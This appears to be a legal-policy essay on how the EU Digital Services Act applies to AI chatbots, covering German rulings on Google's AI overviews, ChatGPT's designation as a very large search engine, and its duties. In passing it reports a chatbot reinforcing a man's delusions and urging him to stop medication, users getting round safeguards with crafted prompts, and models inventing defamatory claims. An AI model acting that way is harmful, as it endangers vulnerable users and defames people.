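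The main counterexample is a ruling by LG Berlin II. A perfume distributor objected when Google's overviews and AI Mode, a conversational search feature, named cheaper imitations of its brands. The court held that Google had not "used" the trade marks, because it neither controlled the content nor presented it as its own commercial communication. The court reasoned that a reasonably attentive user would see only a new format for search results. It relied on the part of *Google France* about trade mark use and did not discuss the DSA's exemptions.

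The Munich and Berlin courts disagree about Google's AI overviews. The Munich court stressed Google's control of the algorithms, while the Berlin court thought the content depended on what other people had published. Part of the disagreement comes from the facts. In the Berlin case, other websites had compared the perfumes with imitations, whereas in the Munich case no website had linked the publishers to the suspect companies. The Berlin court's description of an overview as a summary of other people's content is plausible when the summary is accurate, but much less so when the model has invented the claim.

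According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, courts stop treating a service as a neutral intermediary if users understand its AI output as the provider's own statement. A prominent warning might therefore help a provider under German law, as TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* suggests. Such a warning should make no difference to the DSA's hosting exemption, which depends on who supplied the information. A provider that wins on the Berlin reasoning needs no exemption, because trade mark law does not cover its conduct.

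Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees convergence in the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich rulings. This is partly right, but it omits the Berlin ruling, and the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle. None of the five national rulings binds courts elsewhere in the EU. All except Hamm are interim, decided quickly and on limited evidence, and interim cases cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice. The Hamm case can, because the court there granted permission to appeal, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final as of June 2026. Google had a month to appeal against the Munich judgment, but TCI Law could not establish whether it had done so. Only the EU Court of Justice could settle what the DSA's exemptions mean across the EU.

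### The stick-and-carrot proposal

Some scholars would give chatbot providers a host's exemption from liability for illegal output, even though the definition of a host fits them badly. Providers would also have to meet the DSA's due diligence obligations. Bassini and Palumbo, writing on Verfassungsblog in April 2026, call this a "stick-and-carrot" approach and draw on Botero Arcila and on Hacker and his colleagues.

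Bassini and Palumbo think it would be paradoxical if these duties covered X with Grok built in but not a similar standalone chatbot. They defend the exemption on practical grounds, arguing that it would offset the burden of the duties, avoid strict liability for the output of a "black box", and help European companies compete, especially smaller ones.

If a provider is liable for every false accusation from the moment the model generates it, the safest course is to stop the model from criticising anyone. TCI Law points out that such a chatbot would be useless to someone asking whether a suspicious email was a phishing attempt. Strict liability is a less convincing worry, at least in Germany, where damages for injury to reputation generally require fault, although an injunction does not.

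The Munich court's point about the gap in protection is a good answer to the proposal. The victim of a defamatory post can at least sue the user who wrote it. In this case, the person searching for the publishers had only asked about a scam, and the law firm had written about somebody else, so exempting Google would have left the publishers with no one to sue for the harm done before they notified Google. After that, they would have had a remedy only for statements whose illegality was clear enough.

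A narrower exemption could avoid most of these problems. LG München I left open whether a provider's duty to check might begin only with a notice, but refused to limit that duty to obvious violations, because Google could compare the overview with its sources. If the duty began only with a notice, providers would not have to check every answer in advance, and victims could still get harmful falsehoods stopped. However, victims would not be compensated for harm before the notice. The rule would also work less well for a chatbot that answers without a web search, since there may be no sources to check. Lawmakers can also impose duties on chatbot providers without offering any exemption in return.

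### Would a platform label have protected OpenAI?

After the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argued that calling it a platform "would have handed OpenAI a liability shield". According to the article, platforms get the liability exemption for hosts, and treating ChatGPT as one would have implied that its output is other people's material.

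Designation as a very large platform or search engine does not itself exempt a company from liability, because Articles 4 to 6 of the Digital Services Act, which contain the exemptions, do not mention either category. A platform can claim the hosting exemption only for content its users supply. Amazon's marketplace is a designated platform, for example, but Amazon cannot use the exemption for a false description it writes for its own goods. If ChatGPT counted as a platform because of its public custom GPTs, OpenAI would gain no new protection, since it can already claim the exemption as a host for what the GPTs' builders uploaded.

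Google's case in Munich supports the same conclusion. Google Search had been a designated search engine for three years when the court ruled. Google kept the benefit of the lenient German rule for its list of links but lost it for the overview above them, even though the same designation covered both.

The Next Web has a point about the reasoning behind a designation. To call ChatGPT a platform, the Commission would have had to identify what user information ChatGPT disseminates to the public. If it had named the output, OpenAI would have cited the decision in defamation cases to argue that users supplied the false statements. Article 82 of the DSA bars national courts from contradicting a Commission decision on the same matter, so the argument would have had some force. But the decision would have settled which duties OpenAI has, not who supplied a particular false sentence, and the Commission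 could have based a platform designation on custom GPTs alone.

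## What duties follow, and the designation of ChatGPT

The DSA's due diligence obligations come in tiers, which follow the same definitions as the liability exemptions. In the final text, which the Council of the European Union and the Parliament adopted in 2022, the main duties are:

| Tier | Main duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| All intermediaries | Contact points for authorities and users; a legal representative if the company has no EU establishment; clear terms; a yearly report on content moderation | 11–15 |
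| Hosts | Notice and action; reasons for users whose content or accounts they restrict; reports to the authorities of suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | 16–18 |
| Online platforms | An internal complaints system; priority for notices from approved expert bodies ("trusted flaggers"); no manipulative design; labels on adverts; protection of minors | 20–28 |
| VLOPs and VLOSEs | Risk assessment and mitigation; yearly audits; a recommender option without profiling; an advertising repository; data access for researchers | 34–42 |

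A very large search engine has the duties in the first and last rows. It has the duties of hosts only if it counts as a host, which is still unsettled. The platform row doesn't apply to search engines, except that they too must publish their EU user numbers every six months.

### What turns on the label

Under Article 16, a host must give the builder whom ChatGPT falsely described as a convicted fraudster an easy electronic way to report the statement. It must then confirm receipt, decide diligently, and tell him the decision and how he can contest it. A search engine that isn't a host has none of these duties under the DSA, though he could still go to a national court.

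In practice the builder can fill in a form that OpenAI offers "pursuant to Article 16" on its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The company therefore seems to accept that it hosts something, but it doesn't specify what. Article 16 may cover output in any case, because it refers to items of information on the host's service and doesn't require them to come from a user. But a notice should give the item's exact electronic location, such as a web address. An answer in somebody else's private chat has no public address, and he may know of it only from a screenshot.

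Article 17 is narrower, because it requires a host to give reasons only when it restricts information "provided by the recipient". OpenAI would therefore have to explain to a user why it had removed their custom GPT. It probably doesn't have to give reasons when ChatGPT refuses to answer a question, since that restricts nothing the user provided.

The platform duties that designation as a search engine doesn't impose matter more. Article 25, on manipulative design, and Article 28, on minors, bind only online platforms. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists Article 28 and Article 26, on advert labels, among the rules that apply on designation, but they apply to ChatGPT only if it is also a platform, perhaps because of its public custom GPTs. The same is true of the rules on trusted flaggers, which Bassini and Palumbo, on Verfassungsblog,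 count among the DSA's attractions for regulating generative AI.

### The designation

The Commission can designate a search engine as very large once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, OpenAI reported on 22 October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had averaged 120.4 million over the six months to 30 September 2025.

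Classification then took another ten months, even though Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines in its transparency reports since 2024. In February 2026 Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish by the end of March (Stieffatre, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, 2026). On 10 April a spokesman said that officials were still assessing the figures (Reuters, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI published a new average of 159.1 million for the six months to 31 March 2026, three and a half times the threshold.

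On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the third after Google Search and Bing (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The published reasoning is very short. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's explanation that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, including by searching the web, and is "hence" a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". This doesn't explain which of the three kinds of intermediary ChatGPT is, or what the designation means for the parts of the service that aren't search.

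The full decision might answer both questions, but the Commission had not published it by 2 September, when the media lawyer Mast (2026) commented on it in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*. No public version appears to have followed by early December, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal request for information to OpenAI under the new regime. Mast thought the classification defensible because the definition of a search engine includes the words "in any format", and took the word "hybrid" as a sign that the Commission had struggled with the classification.

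The additional duties start four months after notification, in January 2027 according to the European Commission. Some news reports gave earlier dates. ChatGPT's search audience has kept growing, reaching 185.6 million in the six months to 30 September 2026 by OpenAI's count.

### Which users count

These figures cover only ChatGPT's search features. Under Article 3(q), an active recipient of a search engine is, roughly, someone who has entered a query and seen indexed information in response. OpenAI therefore leaves out people who chat without using search.

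Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT. They point out that search is available to all users and that the system determines when it runs, so it makes little sense to separate users by a choice they may not have made. They would also include users whose prompts never trigger a search, because they think a model's parameters work like an index. For those users, OpenAI's method fits the wording of Article 3(q) better, because ChatGPT hasn't shown them anything from an actual index.

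The two methods may produce similar totals. Lorente and Gardhouse report that 46 percent of prompts trigger a search. If prompts were independent, someone who sent five in a month would have a 95 percent chance of triggering at least one search. Prompts aren't independent, and a person who uses ChatGPT only to edit emails may never trigger a search, but most regular users probably count under either method. Vermeulen and Lemoine call the 159.1 million search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU user base, but that number equals more than a third of the EU's population, so it must be a large share of the user base. Their description fits ChatGPT's usage better than its user base, since people who sometimes search may mostly use ChatGPT for other things.

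The online retailer Zalando's court challenge to its designation set a partial precedent. Zalando sells its own goods beside those of outside sellers, and it couldn't show which customers had seen only its own goods. In September 2025 the EU's General Court allowed the Commission to count all its customers. The ruling would help the Commission against a chatbot provider that couldn't separate its search users from its other users, but OpenAI evidently can.

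The dispute does not affect ChatGPT's designation, because even the narrow count is far above 45 million. But the dispute could determine whether a smaller chatbot close to the threshold is designated.

### The duties as they apply to a chatbot

#### Risk assessment and mitigation

Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks that stem from ChatGPT's design, functioning or use. It must do so every year and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that this may be demanding for AI companies because their models and features change so often. A new model can alter ChatGPT's answers on every subject at once, so there is a good case for treating a major model update as such a launch. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI will be assessing risks almost continuously.

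The risks fall into four groups. The first, the dissemination of illegal content, fits social networks better than chatbots, since each of ChatGPT's answers normally reaches only one person. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT has no reposting or followers, but think the risk is comparably serious because ChatGPT can tailor illegal material to whoever asks for it and users can still get around its safeguards with carefully worded prompts. Their argument is persuasive for instructions on committing fraud, where one capable reader is enough to cause harm, but less so for defamation, where the harm grows with the audience.

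The second group is fundamental rights, including media pluralism, and the third is elections, public debate and public security. The search label fits both groups well. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and how this affects publishers' visibility. Lorente and Gardhouse add that a single confident answer gives people less reason to compare sources than a page of links does.

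The last group covers public health, minors, gender-based violence, and physical and mental well-being. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a New York Times investigation into a vulnerable man whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The chatbot encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and to use more ketamine. This is probably the kind of chatbot harm that worries people most, and it least resembles what a search engine does.

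Mast expects the assessments to differ from those of ordinary search engines, partly because AI developers already test their systems in laboratory conditions. He wants the assessments to also examine how people in the EU use the service. Both are needed, since a test with a few scripted questions would be unlikely to reveal a dependency that develops over months of conversation.

Once OpenAI has identified a risk, Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it. Google can remove or demote a link, but OpenAI has to change what a model will write. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) divides the available methods into those that shape the model's behaviour, such as choosing its training data and fine-tuning it, and those that filter inputs and outputs after release. Other measures would change only the app. In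 Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, for example, Bassini suggests that the Commission could require emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger.

#### Audits and researchers' access

An independent auditor must check OpenAI's compliance every year. Auditing a chatbot will be hard, because the same question can produce different answers and OpenAI may have replaced the model by the time the auditor reports. An auditor will probably learn more from OpenAI's testing records and large samples of answers than from checking individual answers.

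Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. Others, including those at nonprofits, can use publicly accessible data on the service's interface. The organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using the vetted route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think Article 40 will let outsiders investigate ChatGPT in a similar way.

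The public route will be much less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, where posts are visible to everyone, because most of what ChatGPT writes is in private conversations. Researchers will need the vetted route to study those, and conversations about illness or relationships are highly sensitive, so disputes over confidentiality seem likely. Experience elsewhere isn't encouraging. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications for researcher access by the end of 2025 and that the applicants withdrew six.

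#### Advertising and personalisation

OpenAI began showing adverts to some European users of ChatGPT in August 2026, the month of the designation. Article 39 requires it to publish a searchable archive of these adverts, listing each one's content, advertiser, dates, main targeting criteria and the number of people it reached. Each entry must stay up for a year after the advert last appears. According to PPC Land, OpenAI initially selects adverts by conversation topic, general location and type of device. If advertisers can choose the topics, the archive should show, for example, whether a lender is paying to appear in conversations about debt.

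Very large services that use recommender systems must also offer a version that isn't based on profiling. This duty is harder to apply because, as Bassini points out in Il Sole 24 Ore, somebody must first decide when a chatbot is recommending anything. A list of restaurants after a web search seems a fairly clear case. If the duty also covers ordinary answers that ChatGPT adapts to a user's past conversations, OpenAI may have to offer a version without that memory.

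#### Enforcement

The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Hajdari reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it has fined three companies so far: X (€120 million), the shopping platform Temu (€200 million) and Temu's competitor AliExpress (€550 million). Temu's fine, for failing to assess risks properly, came almost exactly two years after the platform was designated. At that pace, OpenAI would not face a fine until the second half of 2028. Mast adds that no penalty follows automatically if OpenAI misses the January deadline.

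### Is conversation without search covered?

Politico's Eliza Gkritsi and Pieter Haeck, as summarised by The Next Web, think the designation leaves most of ChatGPT's conversations uncovered. If a user asks who is standing in a local election, the DSA's strictest duties should apply to the answer. They may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for, although misinformation could do at least as much harm there.

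Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA as a member of the European Parliament, called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine". She said the strongest obligations do not cover the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or that its design manipulates them or gets them hooked. She wants the Commission to explain how the law already in force deals with these risks. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform, and part something closer to a publisher of its own content. The DSA has no category for publishers of their own content.

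Article 34 covers risks from a designated service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may be a related system of the search engine. They also note that the Commission doesn't appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision, whereas it designated Snapchat for its social networking and not for its messaging.

The Snapchat comparison shows that the Commission can designate a product by name when only part of it qualifies. But it supports the critics at least as much, because the designation didn't cover Snapchat's messaging. The Commission also left out WhatsApp's messaging when it designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of Channels, its broadcasting feature.

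The argument about related systems is better, because ChatGPT isn't built like WhatsApp. WhatsApp's channels and private messages serve different purposes, and users can tell them apart. In ChatGPT, the same model writes answers with and without a search, and a user may not notice the difference. It would be strange to treat the model as part of the search engine for one message and unrelated to it for the next. OpenAI could reply that a system is "related" only in what it contributes to search, so a dependency that a user develops over months of conversation without searching is unrelated to the designated service. Article 34 allows either reading, but the broader one seems more natural, because the article refers to risks from the related systems themselves and expressly includes algorithmic systems.

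The broader reading would indirectly address much of Schaldemose's concern. Under that reading, the Commission could require OpenAI to assess addictive design as a risk to mental well-being and then reduce it, even though it couldn't enforce Article 25's ban on manipulative design against ChatGPT as a search engine. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now similarly sees the designation as an opportunity to examine design decisions and treat ChatGPT as a product.

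### Why the AI Act doesn't fill the gap

OpenAI already has to assess systemic risks under the AI Act, which puts duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission started enforcing them a year later. According to The Next Web, the expert group working on them singled out nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control over models, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. A teenager's emotional dependency on a chatbot does not fit well into any of these categories. Leufer complains that the guidance pays more attention to supposed threats to humanity's survival than to people's fundamental rights.

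Even a longer list would leave a gap, because the duties concern the model before anyone builds a product around it. Bassini and Palumbo give the example, on Verfassungsblog, of a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The model's provider can test how it responds to prompts about suicide and train it to respond better. But someone also has to decide when the app should display a warning, end the conversation or contact the emergency services, and these are decisions about the product. Bassini and Palumbo acknowledge that the separation isn't complete, since the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harms that spread from a model to the products built on it. A careful provider would therefore anticipate some of these harms.

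Mast hopes the two laws will complement each other, with the AI Act covering the model and the DSA covering the service as people use it. Recital 118 of the AI Act complicates this division. If a model is part of a designated platform or search engine, a provider that follows the DSA's rules on risk is presumed to have also met the matching AI Act duties, unless the model creates significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. OpenAI shouldn't be able to benefit from this presumption for conversations it argues are outside the designation.

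### Why Grok was easier to reach

The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems on 26 January 2026, seven months before it designated ChatGPT. It didn't first have to decide what kind of service a chatbot is, because Grok was a feature of X, which had been a designated platform since 2023. The Commission could therefore examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. ChatGPT wasn't part of a service that had already been designated. A Commission source told Stieffatre that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been built into a social network, as Grok was.

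This makes a company's duties depend on how it packages a chatbot, even if the model and the answers are identical. Çetin and colleagues found the same problem when they compared Microsoft's Copilot, which is built into Bing; Google's Gemini, which is partly integrated into Google's other services; and ChatGPT, which is a separate product. All three serve a similar purpose for someone looking for information, but the rules applied to them in different ways.

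The designation reduces this disparity for chatbots that search the web, and Mast expects the Commission to designate more of them as they pass 45 million users. But a companion chatbot that never searches the web could have 100 million users in the EU and still have none of the duties in Articles 34 to 42, unless it also publishes material that its users have supplied or belongs to a service that the Commission has already designated.
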